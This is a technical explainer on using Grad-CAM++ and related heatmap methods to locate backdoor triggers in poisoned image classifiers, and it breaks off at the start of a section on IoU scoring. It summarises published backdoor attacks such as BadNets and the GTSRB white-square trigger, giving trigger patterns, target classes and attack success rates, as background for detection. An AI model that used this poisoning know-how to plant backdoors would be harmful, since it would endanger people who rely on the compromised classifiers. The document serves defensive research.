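# Grad-CAM++ heatmaps for locating backdoor triggers in images, and the limits of explaining one image at a time

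## Backdoor triggers, heatmaps and what it means to locate a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, usually by adding doctored examples to its training data. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. It then outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. In an image classifier, the trigger can be as simple as a small white square in one corner. One common way to look for the pixels that set off a suspected backdoor is to draw a heatmap, a grid over the image in which high values mark the regions that contributed most to the model's output. Grad-CAM++ is one of several heatmap methods, and it computes the grid from gradients inside the network.

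How well heatmaps locate a backdoor trigger depends on the method and on what one means by locating it. People mean at least three different things.

### A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor

Most of the image classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass a grid of pixel values through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one channel of output, called a feature map. A feature map is a grid of numbers that are high where the image contains the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge or a patch of red, and low elsewhere. Feature maps are usually coarser than the image. For example, the digit classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg studied in *BadNets* (2017) takes in 28 × 28 pixels, and its second convolutional layer produces 32 feature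 maps of 8 × 8.

The last layers combine the feature maps into one number for each class, the class score, or $S^c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S^c}}{\sum_k e^{S^k}},$$

and the model outputs the class with the highest probability. Because every score appears in the denominator, a pixel can make a class more probable without raising that class's score at all, by lowering the scores of the others.

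*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that detects and repairs poisoned images. The paper uses a backdoored classifier for GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. The trigger is a white square at the bottom right of an image, which makes the model output class 28, "watch for children". The model has 96.29% accuracy on clean images, which lack the trigger, and the attack succeeds on 97.24% of poisoned images, which carry it. In one example, the model classifies a sign of class 25 as class 28 when the square is present, and as class 25 again when the system masks the square.

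In the BadNets patch attack, Gu and colleagues superimposed a pattern about the size of a Post-it note on photographs of US stop signs, labelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign detector on them along with the ordinary images. When the pattern was a yellow square, the model labelled 90.3% of the stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on clean images would have had little reason to reject it. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

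Let $x$ be a clean image and $x'$ the poisoned version. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping step as

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta,$$

where the multiplication works pixel by pixel. $M$ is the mask, a grid the size of the image with values between 0 and 1, and it fixes where the trigger goes and how opaque it is. $\Delta$ is the pattern, and it fixes what the trigger looks like. Where $M$ is 1, the pattern's pixel replaces the image's. Where $M$ is 0, the image stays as it was and the contents of $\Delta$ make no difference. For the traffic sign, $M$ is 1 inside the square at the bottom right and 0 everywhere else, and $\Delta$ is white inside the square. Values in between blend the two: with $M = 0.2$, a dark pixel of value 50 under a white pattern of value 255 becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 255 = 91, which is a faint stain and no longer a sticker.

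The trigger here is located exactly at the pixels where $M$ is not zero. Other triggers can't be located this precisely. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists diffuse patterns, natural accessories such as glasses, and geometric warps, which move pixels instead of covering them.

### Why a planted trigger is a good test of a heatmap

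An attribution method assigns parts of an input a share in the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the result for one input as a list of numbers $e_1, \dots, e_D$, in which $e_j$ estimates how important feature $x_j$ was for the prediction $f(x)$. For an image, the features can be single pixels or larger patches. Arranging the numbers in the shape of the image and colouring them produces a heatmap. By this definition, an attribution applies to one prediction on one image.

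Heatmaps are hard to check. If the heatmap for a photograph of a bird highlights the branch, either the heatmap is wrong or the model learned to recognise birds by their branches, and nobody knows which. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the correct explanation for a real photograph depends on what the model learned. An outline of the bird is therefore no substitute for it. Human judgement isn't a substitute either. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues argue in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that people favour heatmaps that match their own expectations, which penalises a method that correctly shows a model doing something strange.

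Heatmaps are easier to check with a backdoor, because the tester planted the trigger and knows where it is. The tester can also confirm that the model uses the trigger, because adding it changes the predicted class. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a yellow square makes a model output "tench", a kind of fish. When they stamped the square on a photograph of a harvester, the heatmap highlighted the hay. The hay might have caused an ordinary misclassification, but it is unlikely to have caused this one. The same method works on text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for planting known words as shortcuts, verifying that the model uses them, and checking whether an attribution ranks those words near the top.

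In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out that the trigger's position is the right answer for this test only if the trigger alone accounts for the change in the prediction. They criticize the benchmark of Lin and colleagues for not guaranteeing this. In their own benchmark, they blend the trigger in like a watermark so that it overlaps with many different image contents during training, and they keep the model's errors low on both clean and poisoned images.

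*Feature salience* (2026) cautions that planted structures that stand out visually, as a white square on a traffic sign does, may make attribution methods look better than they are. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers in image classifiers, eases this concern somewhat by comparing clean and backdoored models on stamped images. In ResNet and VGG, two standard network designs, adding the trigger moved the backdoored model's heatmap to the trigger but left the clean model's heatmap where it was, so conspicuousness alone was evidently not enough to attract the heatmap. In AlexNet, an older design that had learned the backdoor poorly, the heatmap spread over the whole image. This was more likely a failure of the attack than of the heatmap, which is why the backdoor should be tested before anything is graded against it.

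### Three questions in one

For the stamped traffic sign, "Which pixels drive the output?" could mean three things. It could mean which pixels raised the score for class 28 on this image, which pixels would change the output if someone replaced them, or which pixels the model will respond to in images nobody has seen yet. These questions are easy to confuse because "the white square" is a decent answer to all three, but their answers can differ.

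Most German warning signs, including "watch for children" (class 28), have a red triangular border. On a poisoned image of another warning sign, the border is therefore genuine evidence for class 28 and probably raises its score with or without the square. A class-28 heatmap that highlights both the border and the square may accurately show what raised the score. But the border was also there before the square was added, when the model output the correct class. Covering the square restores that class, while covering only the border may well leave the output at class 28.

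Since $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the square, stamping shows that replacing the pixels there changes the output. It does not show that the rest of the image contributed nothing to the score, which a tester assumes when counting every highlighted pixel outside the square as an error.

An attribution can also give a feature no importance even though replacing that feature would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method assigns the variable no importance, yet resetting it would bring the output back to 0. A classifier's response to a trigger could well flatten in the same way. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a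 3 × 3 black-and-grey square as the trigger, then varied the brightness of the grey pixels at test time. Brightening them did not weaken the attack, but darkening them weakened it sharply. This only suggests a flat response, because they measured how often the classifiers chose the target class, which can stay constant while the score changes.

"Replace" also needs a precise definition. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that produce a total capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. An extra dollar adds almost ten times as much capital if it goes into the second investment. But removing the first investment reduces the final capital by 105,000 dollars, while removing the second reduces it by only 10,000. Small changes and complete removal therefore rank the two investments in opposite orders, even in a model this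 simple. With pixels, one must also choose the replacement values. Usman and colleagues set the pixels to a neutral value such as zero, because a defender does not have the clean original. Researchers who added the trigger themselves can restore the original pixels.

The number of pixels replaced at once also matters. If half of the white square were enough to set off the backdoor, replacing any single pixel in it would make no difference, even though the pixels together determine the class. Lin and colleagues show the opposite case, in which restoring only part of a trigger undoes the misclassification.

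In one experiment, they used a ResNet-50 with a 20 × 20 trigger in the corner and drew a box around the region highlighted by Grad-CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM++. The overlap between box and trigger, divided by the total area they covered, averaged only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. A 50 × 50 box around the whole trigger would score 0.16, and so would an 8 × 8 box inside it. Yet putting back the original pixels inside the box restored the correct class in 100% of the images. The box outlined the trigger poorly but was good enough for choosing which pixels to replace.

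*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) implies that, for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, a user of certain attribution methods cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the output responds when a feature changes. The theorems apply to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output on this input and the average output on some set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods, satisfy both conditions. The proof does not cover Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, but it is a reason to be cautious with them. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the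 feature, running the model again, and repeating, which can be done with any model.

A heatmap explains the model's response to one image, but a defender usually cares about how it will respond to the next. Suppose the heatmap marks the white square perfectly and covering the square restores class 25. The model might respond to a white square anywhere, to a white square only in that corner, or to any bright patch in that corner. The heatmap could look the same in each case. When Li and colleagues moved their trigger two or three pixels from its position in the training images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Their model had learned to respond to a pattern in a particular position, which no single heatmap could have shown. Usman and colleagues go further and argue that one image's heatmap may fit that image too closely to show which pixels matter in unseen images.

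Clean images are usually even less informative. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for a GTSRB classifier that centre on the sign when the image is clean and around the patch when it is poisoned. The clean heatmap may be right that the sign raised the score, but it doesn't show that adding the patch would change the predicted class. Gu and colleagues found a likely mechanism in their own sign detector, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the image. Those neurons are inactive on a clean image, so a heatmap built from that layer has no response to the trigger to display.

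An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It uses a model that relies on a 5 × 5 marker in the top left corner. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the marker's region on 100% of the marked images and on 92% of the clean ones, which had no marker. A simpler saliency heatmap did so on 56% of the clean images. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, as a way to detect a shortcut even from an image that does not contain it. That is fair if the aim is to learn what the model will do on other images, but a peak over a corner with no marker is at best a misleading account of which pixels raised the score on this one. It is unclear why this model behaved so differently from the backdoored sign classifiers. One guess is that a backdoored model still has to learn the signs properly, whereas a model with a shortcut can rely on the marker instead.

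## How Grad-CAM++ computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM++ belongs to a family of methods that take their name from class activation mapping, or CAM. Each of them builds the heatmap for one class out of the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on such methods and give their common form as

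$$L_{ij} = h\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and the map weight $w_k$ is the number that multiplies every activation in feature map $k$. The function $h$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the map weights. Suppose some feature maps in the traffic-sign classifier respond to the white-square trigger and others to red borders. The heatmap for "watch for children" will single out the square only if the maps that respond to it get much larger weights than the others.

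### CAM and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in a particular way. A global average pooling layer replaces each of the last feature maps with its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages:

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map. The weights $w_k$ are ordinary parameters that the network learned for class $c$. Changing the order of the sums gives

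$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

and the part in brackets is the CAM heatmap. Its values average out to the class score, so each value is the contribution of one position. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the heatmap of a domed building for the class "dome" highlights the round upper part, while the heatmap of the same photograph for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

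Many networks don't end this way. To apply CAM to AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers with global average pooling and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. For someone examining a suspected backdoor, a bigger problem than the lost accuracy is that the retrained network is no longer the one under suspicion, and retraining may have weakened or removed the backdoor.

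Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Grad-CAM*, needs no retraining. It replaces the learned weights with gradients. The gradient

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

measures how fast the class score rises as one activation increases slightly. The network can compute it for every position of every feature map by backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training. Grad-CAM's map weight is the average gradient over the feature map:

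$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}.$$

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient at every position of a feature map equals CAM's weight for that map divided by $Z$, so Grad-CAM produces the CAM heatmap up to a constant factor. In a network that ends in fully connected layers, the gradient can differ between positions, and Grad-CAM loses those differences when it averages the gradients.

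Selvaraju and colleagues apply a ReLU to the weighted sum because they want only the positions that contribute positively to the class score. They reason that negative positions probably belong to other classes in the image. Without the ReLU, their heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

They also take the gradient of the class score and not of the probability that softmax makes from it. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, works out the difference. If $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for class $c$ before the final ReLU, then using the probability $p_c$ instead of the score gives

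$$\tilde{E}_c = p_c\sum_{m\neq c} p_m\,(E_c - E_m).$$

A heatmap computed from the softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so it can highlight regions that only lower those scores. But all the factors $p_m$ shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain. When a ResNet-18 assigned "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the heatmap from the probability didn't highlight the animal, but the one from the score before softmax did. A backdoored model can be very confident on a poisoned image, so the score is the safer choice. *Grad-CAM ++*, a documentation page for the current software library Xplique, also recommends using the layer before softmax.

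### From Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argue that Grad-CAM's heatmaps get worse when an image contains several objects of the same class, and often cover only part of a single object. The researchers attribute both problems to Grad-CAM's use of a plain average of the gradients.

The Grad-CAM++ paper gives the toy example of a network that detects whether an object is present. The network has three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active. Active cells have activation 1 and gradient 1, and all other cells have 0 for both. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The region that the last map detects is therefore 7.5 times fainter in the heatmap than the region that the first map detects, only because it is smaller. Backdoor triggers are often small compared with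 the object in the image, so a method that corrects this dimming would appeal to people looking for triggers.

The fix is to give each position its own coefficient, the position weight $\alpha^k_{ij}$, and to set negative gradients to zero:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

$Y$ is the class score or some smooth function of it. With $\alpha = 1/Z$ everywhere and no ReLU, the formula reduces to Grad-CAM. In the toy example, the idealised scheme instead sets $\alpha$ at each active cell to 1 divided by the sum of the gradients in that map. All three map weights are then 1, so all three regions are equally bright.

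Real activations and gradients are not all 0 or 1, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a general formula. They assume that $Y$ has the same form as the score in a CAM network, $Y = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, substitute the expression for $w_k$, and leave out the ReLU. They then differentiate both sides with respect to one activation $A^k_{ij}$, treating the position weights as constants. Writing $Y'$, $Y''$ and $Y'''$ for the derivatives with respect to that activation, and $\Sigma A$ for the sum of feature map $k$, they get

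$$Y' = \sum_{a,b}\alpha^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + \Sigma A\cdot\alpha^k_{ij}\,Y''.$$

Differentiating again gives $Y'' = 2\alpha^k_{ij}Y'' + \Sigma A\cdot\alpha^k_{ij}Y'''$, which they solve for the position weight:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + \Sigma A\cdot Y'''}.$$

The plain class score is no use as $Y$ here. If only linear and ReLU layers follow the feature maps, the second and third derivatives of $S^c$ are zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore choose $Y = \exp(S^c)$. Its derivatives are $e^{S}g$, $e^{S}g^2$ and $e^{S}g^3$, where $g$ is the gradient of the class score at that position, so

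$$\alpha = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\,\Sigma A} = \frac{1}{2 + g\,\Sigma A}.$$

The simpler form on the right comes from *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022). The two forms differ only where $g$ is zero, because the longer one is undefined there. Implementations set $\alpha$ to zero at those points, which doesn't affect the result because $\alpha$ multiplies a zero gradient. The derivation uses third derivatives, but the result needs only ordinary gradients, so Grad-CAM++ takes about as much compute as Grad-CAM.

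For one image and one class, the whole algorithm is:

1. Run the image through the network, and keep the class score $S^c$ and the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Run one backward pass from $S^c$ to get the gradient $g$ at every position of every feature map.
3. Sum each feature map, and compute the position weights $\alpha = 1/(2 + g\,\Sigma A)$.
4. Compute each map weight by adding up $\alpha\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(g)$ over the map. The factor $e^{S}$ is the same for all maps, so it disappears in the last step.
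5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, and add the results position by position.
6. Apply a ReLU to the sum.
7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. For ResNet-50, Xplique starts from a grid of only 7 × 7.

For a suspected poisoned image, $c$ is the class that the model actually output.

The ReLU in step 6 usually has no effect. If the feature maps come from a layer that ends in its own ReLU, the activations can't be negative. The map weights can't be negative either, so the sum can't be. In Grad-CAM, by contrast, a feature map with a negative weight subtracts heat wherever it is active. Grad-CAM++ never subtracts heat, which probably helps explain why its heatmaps cover more of the object. Cai suspects that such methods are good at outlining whatever is in the foreground and less good at explaining the prediction.

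### What the position weights do

In the toy example, let the gradient of the class score be 1 at each active cell. The closed form gives position weights of 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4 in the three maps, and therefore map weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. These are much closer together than Grad-CAM's, but they are not equal. How close they come depends on the size of the gradient:

| Scheme | 15 active cells | 4 active cells | 2 active cells | Largest ÷ smallest |
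|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, $g = 1$ | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 7.5 |
| Idealised scheme | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed form, $g = 0.01$ | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 7.0 |
| Closed form, $g = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Closed form, $g = 10$ | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

A position with a positive gradient adds $\alpha g = g/(2 + g\,\Sigma A)$ to its map's weight. When $g\,\Sigma A$ is small compared with 2, this is about $g/2$. The position weights are then all close to 1/2 and might as well not be there. What remains is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+:

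$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}).$$

When $g\,\Sigma A$ is large, the position adds about $1/\Sigma A$, regardless of the size of its gradient. Every position in the map with a positive gradient then counts equally. The closed form comes near the idealised scheme only in this case.

We can tell which case applies in a network with global average pooling, because the gradient at each position is CAM's weight divided by $Z$. This makes $g\,\Sigma A$ equal to CAM's weight times the average activation, which is feature map $k$'s contribution to the class score. If 512 feature maps together produce a score of 20, the average contribution is about 0.04, which gives a position weight of 0.49. Some maps contribute more than the average, and others contribute negative amounts, but a single map would have to contribute several points to the score to move its position weights far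 from 1/2.

The toy example is also a poor guide to such networks. It assumes that the gradient is zero wherever the feature map is inactive, which is why Grad-CAM gives small regions less weight. With global average pooling, the gradient is the same everywhere in the map, so a map with only two active cells doesn't lose weight for being mostly empty. For the same reason, the position weights in Grad-CAM++ don't vary within a map.

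A backdoor might be the exception, because a few feature maps that respond only to the trigger, like the neurons that Gu and colleagues found, could account for much of the target class's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such map contributes 8 points to the score and an ordinary map contributes 0.04. In a network with global average pooling, the trigger's map adds 200 times as much total heat as the ordinary map under Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM+. Under Grad-CAM++, a map that contributes $x$ adds total heat proportional to $x/(2+x)$, so the ratio falls to about 41. Whatever the numbers, the position weights scale down larger contributions more, so they would make a strong trigger stand out less.

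### The original evidence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two methods mainly by a measure called average drop. They multiply the image by its heatmap, pixel by pixel, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright. They then give the result, which they call an explanation map, back to the network. If $p_i$ is the network's confidence in the class for the full image $i$ and $o_i$ is its confidence for the explanation map, then

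$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i - o_i)}{p_i}.$$

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop, and a rise counts as zero. A low average drop should mean that the heatmap kept the parts of the image the network needed for its prediction.

On the validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average drop in confidence for a VGG-16 was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. Confidence rose on 17.05% of the images with Grad-CAM++ and 13.42% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ had the smaller drop on 70.72% of the images. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller set of photographs, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower average drop, 19.53% against 28.54%, but confidence rose more often with Grad-CAM.

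The advantage varied widely between networks. On ImageNet it was about 20 percentage points for AlexNet, 10 for VGG-16 and only 1.5 for ResNet-50 (28.90% against 30.36%). AlexNet and VGG-16 have fully connected layers after the feature maps, while ResNet-50 has global average pooling. We would expect this pattern if the toy example describes the first kind of network but not the second, though three networks are limited evidence.

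A method can score well on average drop just by producing large heatmaps. Cai cites a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM, which gives nearly all pixels the same weight and gets a nearly perfect average drop, although its heatmap would not locate a trigger. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem. They kept the same fraction of each image's pixels under both methods, choosing the highest values in each heatmap, and repeated the test with different fractions. At every fraction, the network was at least as confident with the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM++, so heatmap size alone does not explain their result.

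They also tested how well the heatmaps locate objects, on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, kept the positions above a threshold, and scored their overlap with the box by intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Lin and colleagues used for triggers. With a threshold of zero, the two methods were nearly equal, with a mean IoU of 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. At a threshold of 0.25, the means were 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM, and at 0.5 they were 0.28 and 0.16. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were fainter over much of the object, so they lost more of it as the threshold rose.

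Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning compared Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM maps for 250 ImageNet images from the five classes that the network recognised best. Without knowing which method had produced each map, they chose the one that better described the object, or "same" if they saw little difference. Grad-CAM++ received about 44% of the votes, Grad-CAM 22% and "same" 34%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the network. They may be right, but on a poisoned image a good heatmap may need to highlight a patch in the corner instead of the object, and such a map would score poorly by this study's criterion.

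### Is Grad-CAM++ just Grad-CAM with positive gradients?

Lerma and Lucas criticise both the derivation and the need for it. For each class, a single equation defines the position weights, with one unknown for every position of every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps of 14 × 14, so the equation has 100,352 unknowns. Infinitely many sets of position weights satisfy it, so no correct manipulation of the equation could single out one of them.

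The derivation seems to single out one set of position weights because it treats the weights as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. Even if the weights were constants, the derivation would still be wrong, because it leaves out the terms that link different positions and different feature maps.

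The toy example shows that the formula does not solve the equation it came from. With unit gradients, the right-hand side of the defining equation comes to $15\cdot\tfrac{15}{17} + 4\cdot\tfrac{4}{6} + 2\cdot\tfrac{2}{4} \approx 16.9$ times $Y$, when it should equal $Y$. A constant factor does not harm a heatmap, however.

The choice of $Y = \exp(S^c)$ is arbitrary too. Lerma and Lucas point out that $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ would be just as legitimate for any positive $\lambda$, and it gives

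$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\, g\,\Sigma A}.$$

A very small $\lambda$ turns the method into Grad-CAM+, and a very large one gives equal weight to all positive-gradient positions in a map. Values in between give results between these two cases, and nothing in the derivation justifies setting $\lambda$ to 1.

A formula with a faulty derivation can still produce good heatmaps, so Lerma and Lucas measured the position weights in practice. They ran a VGG-16 on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, and found that the non-zero weights clustered around 1/2. In one example image, most of them lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Because these weights are nearly equal, Grad-CAM++ should produce almost the same heatmap as Grad-CAM+.

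To compare the heatmaps, they took 4,219 images for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5. They computed explanation maps as before and, for each image, divided the network's confidence on one method's map by its confidence on the other's. They call the geometric mean of these ratios relative performance, and a value of 1 means the methods do equally well on average.

| Comparison | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the probability |
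|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM evidently comes from discarding negative gradients. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ match more closely when both use the probability, probably because its gradients are smaller. For an image with $p_c$ above 0.5, softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own score by $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is less than 1/4. This would make $g\,\Sigma A$ smaller and bring the position weights even closer to 1/2.

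"Practically equivalent" is a little strong when the methods use the class score, as the original method does. The average difference is 6%, but individual images vary widely. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio is 0.41, so the confidence under one method is often one and a half times that under the other. This hardly matters over a whole dataset, but someone looking at a single suspicious image could see a noticeable difference. Lerma and Lucas also tested only one network, and on ordinary photographs. If the two methods diverge anywhere, I expect it to be in a backdoored network where a few feature maps dominate the target class.

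### Extreme position weights

Lerma and Lucas also found that the formula for the position weights is numerically unstable. When $g\,\Sigma A$ is close to −2, the denominator is close to zero and the position weight can become very large, positive or negative. They found values of −83.78 and 42.94 in a single image, and extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000 across the whole dataset. If values like these entered a map weight, one feature map would outweigh all the others.

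Whether extreme position weights can affect the heatmap depends on the layer. If the layer ends in a ReLU, its activations are never negative, so $\Sigma A$ is not negative either, and $g\,\Sigma A$ can be close to −2 only where $g$ is negative. Step 4 of the algorithm sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the position weight, so the extreme weight is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the heatmap. Where the gradient is positive, the denominator is at least 2, so the position weight is between 0 and 1/2.

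This probably applies to the extreme values that Lerma and Lucas report. They used the layer "block5_conv3", which is the Keras software library's name for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and the Keras version includes the ReLU. If that was their network, every position weight above 1/2 or below zero belonged to a negative gradient, so the instability, though real, had no effect on their heatmaps.

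To show that positive gradients matter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran Grad-CAM++ on PASCAL VOC 2007 without the ReLU on the gradients. The average drop rose from 19.53% to 32.43%, which is worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54%, and Grad-CAM did better on 73.91% of the images. Lerma and Lucas cite this to support their view that Grad-CAM++'s advantage over Grad-CAM comes from the positive gradients. But with position weights near 1/2 and no ReLU, the method should have been almost identical to Grad-CAM. Removing the ReLU also lets in the extreme position weights at negative gradients, which could account for the difference. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for positive gradients than it looks. The direct comparison with Grad-CAM+ doesn't have this problem.

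The protection fails where activations can be negative. For a position with $g = 0.5$ in a feature map that sums to −3.9, the position weight is $1/(2 - 1.95) = 20$. If the sum were −4.1, the weight would be −20. A slight change in the image could thus turn a large positive contribution to the map weight into a large negative one.

Cai describes where negative activations can occur in standard networks. In EfficientNet, the layer before global average pooling ends in SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that lets some negative values through. In Swin Transformers, that layer ends in a normalisation step, which also produces negative values. Even in a ResNet, a user who selects the last convolution itself gets activations of both signs, because normalisation and ReLU come after it.

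Cai tested both choices of layer on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For ResNet-50, moving from the layer after the ReLU to the last convolution raised the average drop from 13.84% to 16.91% with Grad-CAM, and from 14.27% to 21.52% with Grad-CAM++. The larger increase for Grad-CAM++ may be partly due to extreme position weights. But LayerCAM, which has no position weights and also discards negative gradients, went from 14.26% to 19.18%, so much of the increase must have another cause. The layer after the ReLU is the better choice for Grad-CAM++. Where no such layer exists, Grad-CAM+ at least has no denominator that can approach zero.

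### Later comparisons with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM++ has not had a consistent advantage in more recent tests. Using the layer before the final pooling, Cai found a lower (better) average drop for Grad-CAM on ten of twelve networks. Most differences were under one percentage point. The main exception was EfficientNet, with 24.95% for Grad-CAM and 30.42% for Grad-CAM++. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ was ahead by only 0.23 points, compared with the gap of almost ten points that Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found.

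Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, report large differences again, but in both directions. They compared several methods with one of their own on 500 images per dataset. ResNet-50 on ImageNet is the one combination that all three groups tested:

| Test | Layer | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Last convolutional feature maps | 30.4% | 28.9% |
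| Cai | After the final ReLU | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Cai | Last convolution | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Sahar and colleagues | Last convolution | 54.1% | 41.2% |

These results differ in both the size of the drop and which method is better. The set-ups differ in more than the layer. For example, Cai computes gradients from the class score plus the logarithm of the probability. Chance is a poor explanation for the last row, because its standard errors are below two percentage points.

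On flower photographs, Sahar and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the same type of network, with an average drop of 33.0% for Grad-CAM and 46.4% for Grad-CAM++. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes image patches instead of convolutional feature maps, Grad-CAM was ahead by 11 points. A defender can't choose between the two methods based on average drop on ordinary photographs, and would do better to plant a trigger in a network of the same design and check which method's heatmap highlights it.

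## From a coarse map to trigger pixels

Grad-CAM++ computes a coarse map, which is usually enlarged and shown as a smooth heatmap over the photograph. For a 224 × 224 image, ResNet-50's last feature maps are 7 × 7, so their weighted sum contains only 49 numbers. Each number belongs to a cell, a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Interpolation computes all 50,176 pixel values from these 49 numbers, so it makes the heatmap smoother without adding information.

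### What the cell size does to the score

The usual score for a found region $F$ and a true trigger region $T$ is the IoU,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F\cap T|}{|F\cup T|},$$

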